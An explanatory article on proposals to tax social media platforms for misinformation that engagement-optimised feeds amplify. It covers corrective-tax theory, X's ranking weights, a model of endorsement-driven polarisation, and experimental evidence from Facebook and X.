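# Taxing social media platforms for misinformation spread by engagement-optimised feeds

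## Feeds, misinformation and corrective taxes

A misinformation tax is a proposed charge on social media companies for the harm that false content does as it spreads through their feeds. The idea comes from environmental economics. A coal-fired power station's smoke harms people downwind, but its owner has little financial reason to produce less of it unless the government charges for the smoke. Several economists, computer scientists and philosophers argue that companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are in a similar position, because they arrange their feeds to sell more advertising and other people are harmed when this gives falsehoods a wider audience. The proposals differ on whether to charge for views of false posts, likes and shares, users' attention, or advertising revenue.

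### How a feed earns money

Most people pay nothing to use Facebook or Instagram. Instead, the company sells their attention to advertisers. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, trace this business model to Paris in 1836, when two daily newspapers, *Le Siècle* and *La Presse*, charged half as much as their competitors and made up the money by selling advertising space.

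Social media platforms sell advertisers slots between posts. As a user scrolls, software auctions each slot among advertisers who want to reach that sort of person. Each showing of a post or an ad to a user is called an impression, so advertising revenue is the number of ad impressions multiplied by their average price. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about 98 per cent. Ad impressions rose by 10 per cent from a year earlier and their average price by 14 per cent, a combined increase of about 25 per cent that accounts for nearly all of the 26 per cent growth in advertising revenue.

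A platform can sell more ad impressions by finding new users, placing ads more densely, or keeping people on the app for longer. New users are getting scarce for the largest platforms. Meta (2026) counted 3.60 billion people a day on its apps in June 2026, only 3 per cent more than a year before, yet its ad impressions for that quarter grew by 14 per cent. Most of that growth must have come from showing each person more ads, through longer visits or denser advertising.

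Longer visits depend on the recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees. *To Curb Online Harm to Children, Tax Amplification* (Popa-Wyatt, 2026) describes how the recommender maximises the probability that a user will spend more time on the platform, which earns money from that time through ad auctions. The recommender's indirect target is therefore the company's revenue.

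Platforms use engagement as a stand-in for revenue because an ordinary post earns nothing by itself; the money comes from the ads people see as they keep reading. Engagement is measurable activity such as clicks, likes, shares, comments and time spent, which the platform can observe within seconds for every post. Software trained on a long record of this activity can predict how much of it a new post will draw from a given user. An engagement-optimised feed is ordered mainly by those predictions, whereas a chronological feed puts the newest post first. Engagement is a serviceable substitute for revenue, but a platform cannot tell from a like whether the post was true, or what happened afterwards to anyone other than the person who liked it. Popa-Wyatt makes the same point about cost, writing that the quantity the recommender maximises leaves out what schools, parents and health services pay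 for the consequences.

### Misinformation and amplification

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Someone who forwards a bogus cure in good faith is still spreading misinformation. *Misinformation as Information Pollution* (Kazemi and Mihalcea, 2023) uses nearly the same definition: misleading information that people share online, regardless of intent. Kazemi and Mihalcea write that deciding what counts is a democratic task and that different participants might reach different answers, so for now they work on a "know it when we see it" basis rather than drawing a more exact boundary.

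Marshall Van Alstyne, an information economist at Boston University, prefers to define fake news by its effect. In the university's 2019 article *Could Taxes Deter the Spread of Harmful Fake News?*, he describes it as "information that causes harm at scale". The two definitions would produce different tax bills. A hoax photograph of a shark on a flooded motorway is misinformation under the first but probably untaxable under the second, since it hurts nobody. Taken literally, the second also covers true information that does damage, which no advocate of a misinformation tax seems to want.

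Ranking partly determines how many people see a false post. Amplification is the extra reach a post gets from ranking, compared with a stated baseline such as a chronological feed. Popa-Wyatt and Deshmukh, in *‘Polluter Pays’*, give the example of an off-colour joke about a sexual minority. The joke does little to reinforce a stereotype when it is shared between two friends, but its power to do so grows with the audience when a recommender boosts it to millions of people. The person who wrote the joke has no control over that boost.

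The measured amplification of a post depends on the baseline feed used for comparison. Suppose 1,000 people would see a post in a chronological feed and 50,000 see it in the ranked one. Amplification is then 49,000 impressions. If the chronological feed also carried posts from strangers, the same post might have reached 5,000 people without any ranking, and measured amplification would fall to 45,000 although the real feed had not changed. A tax on all views of false posts needs no baseline, but it also charges the platform for views that its ranking did not create.

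### The corrective tax

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. Van Alstyne gives the example of a drunk driver who kills people who happened to be on the same road. His example for misinformation is the 2019 American measles outbreak, which had infected more than 880 people when he wrote. Some parents had read anti-vaccination material online and left their children unvaccinated. A baby too young for the vaccine who catches measles from one of these children had no part in the exchange between the platform, its advertisers and the parents.

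The English economist Arthur Pigou argued in the 1920s that a government could correct a harmful externality by taxing it. A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, is a charge per unit of a harmful activity, equal to the marginal damage, which is the harm that one more unit does to others. Let q be the number of views of false posts, B(q) what the platform earns from them and D(q) the harm they do to other people. Society does best at the level q* where the platform's earnings from one more view equal the harm that view does, B′(q*) = D′(q*). The platform ignores D, so if it must pay a tax of t per view, it goes on showing false posts until B′(q) = t. A government that sets t = D′(q*), the marginal damage at q*, therefore brings the platform to q* without telling it which posts to show.

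In an example with invented figures, a platform could show five batches of false posts, each of which would get a million views. The batches would earn it 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 cents a view more than the next-best honest post, which it would otherwise show instead. Each view of a false post costs other people 2.5 cents.

| Batch | Platform earns | Harm to others | Net effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
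| First | $50,000 | $25,000 | +$25,000 |
| Second | $40,000 | $25,000 | +$15,000 |
| Third | $30,000 | $25,000 | +$5,000 |
| Fourth | $20,000 | $25,000 | −$5,000 |
| Fifth | $10,000 | $25,000 | −$15,000 |

Without a tax, every batch earns something, so the platform shows all five. It makes $150,000, other people lose $125,000, and society gains $25,000 net. If the government charges 2.5 cents a view, the platform drops the fourth batch, which would bring in 2 cents a view and cost 2.5, and the fifth, which is worse. The remaining three earn $120,000 before tax and do $75,000 of harm, so society gains $45,000. The platform also pays $75,000 in tax, but this is a transfer to the treasury and doesn't change the total. With the tax, the platform's profit on each batch equals the figure in the last column of the table.

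Three million views of false posts remain under the tax, because a corrective tax lets a harmful activity continue wherever its earnings exceed the damage it does. In this case, a complete ban would reduce the net benefit to society to zero, $25,000 less than with no government action. That result depends on counting the platform's earnings as a benefit like any other. Anyone who gives no weight to money made from falsehoods will prefer the ban, and adjusting the tax rate will not resolve that disagreement.

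The words "at the best level" in the rule also matter when some views do more harm than others, unlike in the example. Suppose the harm grows as a rumour takes hold, from 0.5 cents a view in the first batch to 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 cents in the next four. Three batches are still the right number, since the third earns 3 cents against 2.5 cents of harm and the fourth earns 2 against 3.5. The correct rate is therefore 2.5 cents. But a regulator who measured marginal damage in the untaxed feed, with all five batches running, would find 4.5 cents. A tax at that rate would drive out the second and third batches too, even though both earn more than the harm they do.

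Any such tax also needs a tax base, the quantity that is taxed. In the example, the base is views of false posts, so somebody has to decide which posts are false. Shares, advertising revenue and user numbers are easier to count but less closely tied to the harm. Popa-Wyatt objects to using revenue because a platform could increase harmful amplification and pay no more tax if its advertising revenue stayed flat.

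### Misinformation as pollution

Kazemi and Mihalcea, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, make the fullest comparison between misinformation and pollution. They begin with the duck test, reasoning that if misinformation looks and acts like pollution, it is information pollution. They compare falsehoods entering people's online social lives to toxins entering a city's drinking water, sometimes with irreparable damage. A company that leaks something poisonous is responsible whether the fault lies with one careless employee or the firm's whole culture, and Kazemi and Mihalcea hold platforms responsible in the same way. They also point to the incentives behind the spread of misinformation. Controversial posts, including misinformation, tend to draw more engagement. The tools that help advertisers find a receptive audience work equally well for people spreading falsehoods. Platforms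 also earn advertising revenue when their algorithms recommend something harmful, and they pay no penalty for it.

Van Alstyne had already made this comparison in a note to readers who had called the 2019 proposal totalitarian. According to Boston University, he likened disinformation in a news feed to carbon monoxide in the air or dioxin in a stream, and added that platforms have too little motive to clean it up because fake news generates engagement.

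A pollution tax is appealing partly because it lets companies choose how to reduce the harm. A factory facing a carbon tax, for example, can install filters or change fuels. Kazemi and Mihalcea expect platforms to vary in the same way. Some might charge toxic users, some might ban them, some might remove the content, and some might leave the advertising business. They consider this variety an advantage because a remedy that works on one platform may fail on another.

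The duck test is a weak argument by itself, because a corrective tax requires only that the harm fall on outsiders and that the platform be able to reduce it, not that misinformation resemble smoke. Misinformation is reasonably similar to pollution on both counts, but some differences affect the design of the tax. Unlike a factory, which makes its own smoke, a platform gives reach to posts that its users write. The harm also varies with the viewer, while a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it. A false post about vaccines may do nothing to a sceptical nurse and a great deal to an undecided parent. Misinformation is also harder to measure consistently than gas, and Kazemi and Mihalcea admit that fact-checkers sometimes struggle to tell fact from fiction. They note that even for carbon, economists regard calculating the ideal rate as "heroic". They propose that a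 government choose a target for reducing misinformation and set the tax to reach it.

### Proposals from 2019 to 2026

In *A Tax That Could Fix Big Tech*, Paul Romer (2019), who had won the Nobel prize in economics the year before, called for a tax on revenue from targeted advertising and accused Facebook and Google of creating "a haven for dangerous misinformation and hate speech". Van Alstyne proposed in 2019 to charge producers of fake news in proportion to the damage they did, and in 2023 Kazemi and Mihalcea proposed charging the platforms instead. *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) proposed a flat tax on digital advertising revenue, which MIT Sloan puts at 50 per cent for companies with more than $500 million a year in such revenue. In September 2025 Belgroun and colleagues proposed a corrective tax on the capture of attention, and that December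 Representative Auchincloss's office (2025) presented a bill in Congress to tax digital advertising and spend part of the proceeds on local journalism. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, February 2026) analysed a tax on each like or share, whatever the content. Popa-Wyatt's Digital Harm Levy, set out in July 2026, would instead be based on the Harmful Content Exposure Rate, the share of a platform's impressions that fall in harm categories set by a regulator. Legislators chose tax bases that are easier to measure. In June 2026 Illinois enacted a tax on social media companies based on their monthly users, and *Illinois Governor Signs Budget, Imposing New Tax on Social Media Companies* (Cortright, 2026) reported that officials expected it to raise $200 million. In September Senator Chris Murphy's office (2026), in *Murphy Introduces Landmark IRL Act Proposal To Combat Social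 Isolation*, announced a federal bill to tax the advertising revenue of the largest algorithmic platforms at rates of up to 50 per cent. The bill's stated concern is loneliness more than misinformation, but a company could avoid the tax by switching off its ranking algorithm.

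## How ranking by engagement can favour false content

Switching off a ranking algorithm reduces misinformation only if the algorithm was giving false posts extra reach. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because a feed ordered by engagement promotes whatever people react to, and on some subjects they react most to posts that are far from the truth. X, formerly Twitter, is a good place to study this because it publishes the code behind its main feed.

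### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

On 13 August 2026, X added its working ranking weights to the public code, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* walks through that release, tracing what happens when a user opens the "For You" feed.

The software first collects a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. A retrieval model picks the others from accounts the user doesn't follow, by comparing posts with a numerical profile of the user that includes recent activity on the platform.

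A ranking model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. Most are probabilities that this user will do something with this post, such as like it, reply, repost it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. A few are amounts, such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking at it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

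p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action, w₁ is the weight on that action, and S is the post's score. In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Rare actions get larger weights partly because their low probabilities would otherwise hardly affect the score. A one-in-10,000 chance that the user will report a post subtracts 0.0234 from the score, which cancels about a 4.7 per cent chance of a like.

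The weights apply to predictions about what the person looking at the feed will do, not to a count of what other people have done. Some people therefore made a mistake when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Someone who believes a false post is unlikely to report it, so the penalty for reports is probably smallest in the feeds of the people most inclined to believe the post.

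The software adjusts the scores before it ranks the posts. It multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, marks down repeated posts by one author, and can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place. The 50 highest-scoring posts then go through visibility checks, which remove some, and the user receives 35. None of the predictions or adjustments that the walk-through describes measures whether a post is true.

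### How the weights set the order

Suppose two posts compete for the top place in a user's feed. One is a water company's accurate account of a brief contamination scare, and the other falsely claims that the company is hiding deaths. The user is more likely to like the accurate post but more likely to share the false one. The figures in this example are invented, and a like always has a weight of 1.

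| | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Score if a share has weight 1 | Score if a share has weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate post | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| False post | 12% | 5% | 0.17 | 0.37 |

If w is the weight on a share, the accurate post scores 0.20 + 0.01w and the false post scores 0.12 + 0.05w. They tie at w = 2, and the false post ranks first at any higher weight. The company can therefore reverse the order for the same user and the same posts by changing only the weight on a share.

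The same change would help a true post that people were eager to share, such as a flood warning. A heavy weight on shares therefore favours falsehood only if people share false posts more readily than true ones. Some evidence suggests that they do. *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation* (Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador, 2021) cites work by Vosoughi and colleagues on Twitter rumours, in which false news travelled farther and faster than true news, and the effect was strongest for politics.

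Companies change these weights often. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* quotes an analyst's reading of the code that Twitter released in 2023, when a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. A reply therefore counted 54 times as much as a like, compared with 10 times in August 2026. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on successive releases, a user called Mick reports that the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by December. Copying a link still had a weight of 20, so it went from 40 times the weight of a like to 28 times in under four months.

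Mick also found an unused rule in the December code that would cut a stranger's post by 70 per cent if it drew more than seven reposts for every hundred likes. X calls this pattern "negativity". If users behaved as the table predicts, the false post would draw about 42 shares per hundred likes and the accurate one 5, so the rule would catch only the false post. The rule would also catch the flood warning if people shared it without liking it.

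### The feedback loop

A user's reactions to the feed are added to the data the software uses to make its next predictions. Fernández and colleagues call this cycle a feedback loop, and say that recommendation algorithms also have a popularity bias: they promote whatever is already getting clicks. Posts far down the feed get fewer views, and so fewer chances to collect reactions, even if people would have liked them. X's boost to little-seen posts from small accounts works against this bias, but only for one post at a time.

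The loop also changes what each person sees, because a reply counts as engagement whether it is friendly or furious. A user who keeps arguing with false posts may therefore see more of them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X's feed gives people more of what they hate. Later, in November 2026, X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, according to Mick. X says in its description of the reply label that predicted replies will not count towards such a post's rank, but Mick could not confirm that this was in operation.

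### A model of endorsement and extreme beliefs

In the example of the two posts, the false one was assumed to draw more shares. Germano and colleagues offer a reason this could happen in politics even if no one prefers falsehood or makes anything up.

The model concerns a question with a numerical answer, θ, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user starts with a private estimate of the answer, x, and each news item contains its own estimate, y. Both sets of estimates follow bell curves centred on the truth, so most users and items are roughly right, a few are badly wrong in each direction, and the errors cancel out on average.

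Users visit the platform one after another and see a ranked list of items. Before clicking, a user can tell only which side of the debate an item is on, as one might from a headline. A benchmark, θ̂, divides the two sides, and in the main version of the model it equals the truth. Most users prefer items from their own side, though the model also allows for some who seek out the other side and some who have no preference. All users are more likely to click on items ranked higher.

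After clicking, the user sees the item's actual estimate and may endorse it. Germano and colleagues call this a highlight, and it stands for a like, a share or anything similar. A user endorses an item only if its estimate lies within half a standard deviation of the user's own, and only if the user is an active type who endorses things at all. The probability of being active rises with the user's distance from the dividing line:

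p(x) = 1 − exp{ −(1/2α) · [(x − θ̂)/σ]^(2α) }, with α ≥ 1

where σ is the standard deviation of users' estimates. If α = 1, a user exactly on the line never endorses anything, a user one standard deviation away is active with a probability of 39 per cent, and a user two standard deviations away with a probability of 86 per cent.

The model's results depend mostly on this assumption, which Germano and colleagues defend with data from Facebook. A 2015 study of more than 10 million American users by Bakshy and others found that shares of political and other serious news were concentrated towards the two ideological extremes, while shares of sport, entertainment and travel stories were not. In a 2025 study by Braghieri and others, ideologically extreme articles were about four times as likely as others to be shared at least 100 times.

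The ranking depends on a running popularity total for each item. After each user's visit, the platform adds:

- 0 if the user did not click on the item;
- 1 if the user clicked on it but did not endorse it;
- 1 + η if the user clicked on it and endorsed it.

The next user sees the items in order of popularity. The platform chooses η, the extra weight given to an endorsement. Facebook in effect raised η when it changed its ranking in 2018.

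Suppose 100 users click on an item close to the truth and 2 endorse it, while another 100 click on an item far from the truth and 10 endorse it. These numbers are invented, but the popularity totals follow from the rule.

| Extra weight η | Popularity of the item near the truth | Popularity of the item far from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 200 |
| 100 | 300 | 1,100 |

If endorsements get no extra weight, the two items are equally popular, because the platform counts only clicks. With a weight of 100, the item far from the truth is nearly four times as popular as the other. It moves up the list, more of the next users click on it, and the committed minority among them endorse it too.

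To find where this process leads, Germano and colleagues let it run with a very large number of users and repeat it many times. They assume that an item's average rank improves in a straight line with its expected popularity, and their simulations with 20 items and 5,000 users support this. The clicks on items with a given estimate y are then approximately proportional to

[1 + η · μ(y)] · f(y)

where f(y) is how common such items are and μ(y) is their propensity to draw endorsements. When η is zero, the expression reduces to f(y), so clicks follow the supply of news and cluster around the truth. As η grows, μ(y) matters more. It is low near the truth, where few users are active, and higher on both sides, so the single cluster of clicks spreads out and eventually splits in two. Germano and colleagues call this "crowding out the truth".

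With α = 1, an item is most likely to win endorsements when it is about 1.2 standard deviations from the truth, where users are both fairly numerous and fairly active. Users at the far ends of the range are the keenest to endorse, but there are very few of them, so the most extreme items do not gain the most. The model is therefore better suited to explaining why a feed fills up with ordinary partisan exaggeration than why a bizarre hoax spreads widely.

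Germano and colleagues prove that a higher η increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation if the dividing line is at the truth and news items are no more spread out than users' beliefs. Engagement, the total of clicks and endorsements, rises because active users see more items they want to endorse while other users keep clicking. Polarisation is the gap between what users on the two sides read. In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increases polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8 and misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6. Users who click on an item from the opposing side are also more likely to land on an extreme one, which may give them an exaggerated idea of what their opponents think.

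A platform that seeks only engagement will choose a high η, although a value near zero would best limit misinformation and polarisation. Germano and colleagues propose a tax on endorsements because of this conflict.

### Distance from the truth

The word "misinformation" has a narrower meaning in the model than in the debate about taxing platforms. It is the average distance between the truth and the estimates in the items that users click on:

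misinformation = average of |y − θ|

Suppose the true answer is 0, one user reads an item with an estimate of +3, and another reads an item with an estimate of −3. Misinformation by this measure is then 3, even though the estimates average to 0 and neither item may contain a false sentence. An honest study with an unlucky sample adds to the measure, while a fabricated story that happens to reach the right answer does not.

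The rise from 2.4 to 3.6 means that users read items 50 per cent further from the truth, not that they see 50 per cent more false posts. These distances are in the simulation's own units, which nobody has fitted to a real feed. A government that wanted to tax views of false posts could not use these figures to estimate how many views it would tax or how much harm each one does.

The measure captures a real loss, because readers who get their news from the two ends of a debate know less about the question than readers of the middle, even if every line they read is defensible. But many of the posts that people usually call misinformation, such as an invented quotation or a doctored photograph, don't fit naturally on a scale from too low to too high. To apply the model to them, we have to assume that committed partisans are especially likely to endorse fabrications that suit their side. This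 assumption is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it.

### When endorsements favour the truth

Germano and colleagues find that the result reverses in a version of their model where the share of users willing to endorse items does not depend on how extreme their views are. Users still endorse only items close to their own view. Since more users hold views near the truth than anywhere else, most endorsements now go to items near the truth, and a higher η ranks those items higher. As η increases from 0 to 100, misinformation falls from 2.4 to 1.7 and polarisation from 1.8 to 1.3, while engagement still rises.

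Germano and colleagues expect this version to fit subjects that don't divide people politically, such as restaurant and hotel reviews, film recommendations, and the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people passed on practical information about symptoms and local infections. Likes and shares on such subjects pool what many people know. A platform that uses the same ranking weights for every subject can therefore improve what people read about hotels while worsening what they read about elections.

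They expect another exception to arise only occasionally, when the dividing line in a debate is far from the truth. Suppose the two sides disagree about whether a vaccine does more good than harm, so the line falls at zero net benefit, but the vaccine is in fact highly beneficial. Users with accurate beliefs are then far from the line, so they are the active ones, and their endorsements raise accurate items in the ranking. A higher η reduces misinformation in this case too.

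This exception may be less rare than Germano and colleagues suggest. In disputes over whether measles vaccination is worthwhile or whether the climate is warming, the evidence strongly favours one side. Advocates of a misinformation tax typically worry about subjects like these. The model's case against a high η is stronger where the truth lies between the two sides' positions, as it may for the effects of a minimum wage or a government's record.

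Both exceptions depend on the assumption that users' beliefs centre on the truth. If many people share the same mistake, they will be the largest group of endorsers, and giving endorsements more weight will pull the ranking towards their error. The model does not cover this situation, although it is an obvious way for a popular falsehood to spread.

### Personalised rankings

In the basic model everyone sees the same list. Germano and colleagues also model a simple form of the personalisation found in real feeds. Users on each side of the dividing line get their own ranking, in which clicks and endorsements from the other side count for only 1 − λ of their normal value. The two rankings are identical when λ = 0, and each ignores the other side altogether when λ = 1.

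More personalisation increases engagement, because users find more items close to their own views near the top of the list. It also increases polarisation, because each side reads more of its own material. Both effects hold even when willingness to endorse is unrelated to extremity. But misinformation hardly changes, because a right-leaning user who would have clicked on an item at −3 now clicks on one at +3, which is equally far from the truth. Raising η still increases misinformation at any level of personalisation, as long as users with extreme views endorse more.

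Other models reach a different conclusion about personalisation. Germano and colleagues cite 2024 work by Acemoglu and others in which the platform shapes the network through which people share posts. In that model, the platform increases engagement by connecting like-minded people, which also increases misinformation. Germano and colleagues leave out sharing networks and fact-checking, and their users see news items only through the ranked list.

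## How much the algorithm adds

Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update of January 2018 comes close to a real-world trial of the endorsement model. It gave clicks less weight in the ranking and gave shares, comments and reactions more. A public post gained reach if the software predicted that a user would reshare it and that the user's friends would then react to, comment on or reshare it. If the model is right, people who got their political information from Facebook should have become more extreme in their views after the update, compared with people who did not.

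### The 2018 update in Italy and the United States

Germano and colleagues looked for this drift in regular Ipsos polls of Italian voters, which interviewed 26,558 people between June 2017 and June 2018. They counted respondents who placed themselves in the centre, centre-left or centre-right as moderate, and everyone further out as non-moderate. Before the update, 36 per cent were non-moderate.

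They then compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. This comparison cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national scandal. After the update, the non-moderate share rose by 4.6 to 5.8 percentage points more in the online group, with the lowest estimate coming from the version with the most demanding controls. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the update, and the gap became statistically significant only in the third month after it.

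Ipsos did not ask who used Facebook, so the study uses being online as a proxy, which is tolerable because almost 80 per cent of Italian internet users were on Facebook at the time. The general election of March 2018 is a bigger problem, since people who follow politics online may have reacted to it differently from others. Germano and colleagues dropped January to March from the data and got larger estimates. But all the remaining months after the update also fall after the election, so this check cannot separate the effect of the new ranking from that of the election result.

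In the United States, Pew Research Center surveys asked people which platforms they used, so Facebook users could be compared with users of other social media. Based on 11,234 responses between January 2016 and July 2019, the update is estimated to have raised the share of Facebook users who called themselves very liberal or very conservative by 4.4 to 7.3 percentage points. The overall share before the update was 19 per cent. Only three of the six surveys took place before the update, so there is little evidence that the groups had been moving in parallel, and the lowest estimate is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

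The Italian polls also measured affective polarisation, meaning warmth towards one's own party and hostility towards its rivals. In the most demanding version of the analysis, it rose by 0.067 points more in the online group. Germano and colleagues describe this as about 0.9 of a standard deviation, but dividing by the standard deviation they report, 0.57, gives about 0.12.

Neither country's data include a measure of false belief. An Italian who moves from the centre-left to the left has not necessarily come to believe anything untrue. The update also made rankings more personal by counting reactions from people who were not a user's friends at 0.3 to 0.5 of full value. In the model, personalisation increases polarisation but hardly affects misinformation. So even if the update did push people towards the extremes, personalisation may have caused part of that shift without much changing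 the amount of misinformation.

A tax on misinformation needs separate evidence on whether ranking raises people's exposure to false content, whether that exposure changes what they believe, and whether it changes what they do.

### Exposure to false content

During the 2020 American election, Meta worked with outside academics to alter the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a reverse-chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while others kept the usual ranking. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

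On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Taken at face value, this means the algorithm reduced people's exposure to misinformation.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) objects that the ranked feed in the experiment was not Facebook's normal one. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset on news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent from early November 2020 to early March 2021. They conclude that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of the 40.9 per cent.

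Allowing for the objection shrinks the result but probably doesn't reverse it. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was 59. Had the emergency changes cut that share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have given about 78, still 22 per cent below the chronological feed. This calculation is rough because the two percentages come from different data and use different definitions of an untrustworthy source. The drop began about six weeks into the experiment, which would make the correction smaller, but a surge of election falsehoods in the same weeks could have hidden part of the changes' effect.

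A corrective tax requires that the platform be able to reduce the harm, and Bagchi and colleagues' result is good evidence that it can. Meta seems to have cut the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources by about a quarter through ranking alone. Some Facebook employees have said the company later withdrew the measures for the sake of growth.

Evidence from Twitter is more mixed. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) recorded what 18 automated accounts saw around the 2022 midterm elections. Each account first followed one Senate candidate. Twice a day it then followed more accounts, chosen either from those retweeted by accounts it already followed or from Twitter's suggestions. The researchers compared each account's ranked feed with its chronological one.

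The ranked feed contained more tweets about false or misleading election stories for right-leaning and neutral accounts. It contained fewer links to low-quality sources overall, but those links made up a larger share of all links for left-leaning and neutral accounts. This can happen if a ranked feed has fewer links of every kind. A platform taxed on each view of a low-quality link would then owe less, even as the quality of the news people saw got worse. The accounts a user followed often mattered more than the algorithm. Duskin and colleagues' accounts never liked or shared anything, so their audit doesn't measure how a user's engagement changes what the feed shows next.

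Earlier audits of Twitter that Duskin and colleagues summarise also produced conflicting results. In a three-week experiment with real users, Wang and others found that the ranked feed showed less news, and that this news came from marginally more trustworthy sources. Bandy and Diakopoulos, who used automated accounts in an earlier period, found that junk news sites and major news brands both gained a larger share of exposure.

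The best-known audit of Twitter's engagement ranking, by Milli and others in 2025, used a browser extension to record participants' feeds. According to Duskin and colleagues, the audit found that ranking did not put users in filter bubbles, but did amplify emotionally charged posts that were more likely to denigrate the other political side. Users also said they did not want the divisive posts. This is strong evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people value. It is much weaker evidence about falsehood, because the audit did not examine accuracy and an insulting post can be accurate.

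In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts that participants would see in X's chronological and ranked feeds in the summer of 2023. News organisations accounted for 26.7 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3 per cent in the ranked one. Political activists' share was higher in the ranked feed, at 27.3 per cent compared with 21.5 per cent, and so was that of entertainment accounts. The researchers classified posts by political leaning and type of account, not by truth, so these figures don't show whether the ranked feed contained more misinformation, although activists may be less careful with facts than newsrooms.

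Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, tried to isolate the part of X's software that favours unreliable posts. They rebuilt the 2023 version, calibrated it with posts from the 2024 election, and simulated how posts would spread under different scoring rules. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 per cent of engagement for low-credibility posts and 46.4 per cent for high-credibility ones. Low-credibility posts got a larger share of their engagement from quick reactions such as likes and retweets.

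X adds its weighted predictions together, so enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies. In the simulations, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure and sometimes widened it. But a threshold that held a post back until the software predicted enough replies and quotes moved exposure away from low-credibility posts without reducing engagement.

If that result holds on the real platform, X could reduce misinformation at little cost, and even a low tax might persuade it to do so. However, Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, and many replies are just angry. They also judge a post by the website it links to, so the study provides little evidence about falsehoods that contain no link.

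### Beliefs and opinions

More exposure matters little if people ignore what they see. The most direct test comes from another part of the 2020 Meta project, reported in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut content from repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70 per cent in some users' feeds. They found no measurable effect on the outcomes they had registered in advance, even among people who had previously seen a lot of that content.

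Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, describes the experiment in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). It lasted three months and involved nearly 16,000 people, half of whom got the cleaner feeds. The outcomes included belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarisation and trust in the media.

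Rizoiu points out that the treatment was small. It removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, or fewer than 300 over the whole period. The comparison group's feeds were also cleaner than usual because of the emergency measures. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice, so undetected falsehoods remained in both groups' feeds. All the participants had volunteered. Of the 30 authors, 12 were current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text.

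The same study measured exposure across 231 million American Facebook accounts. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1 per cent of what the median user saw, but 23 per cent of users received nearly 80 per cent of this content. For the most exposed 2.5 per cent, these sources supplied about 60 per cent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. An average effect is therefore a poor guide to the effect on the people most likely to be harmed, and the estimates for heavy consumers are less precise.

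A null result in a trial of this size also doesn't rule out effects that would matter to a tax authority. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, a trial with 8,000 people in each group would usually miss a difference smaller than about two percentage points. It would not detect a change in belief in one person per thousand, which across 231 million accounts would come to 231,000 people. The experiment makes large short-term effects on the average user unlikely, but it cannot show that the damage per view is zero.

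Other experiments in the Meta project also changed users' feeds without a detectable effect on their political attitudes. Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months, and removing reshared posts had no significant effect on attitudes either. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced content from politically like-minded sources in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, but this did not reduce extremism or hostility between parties.

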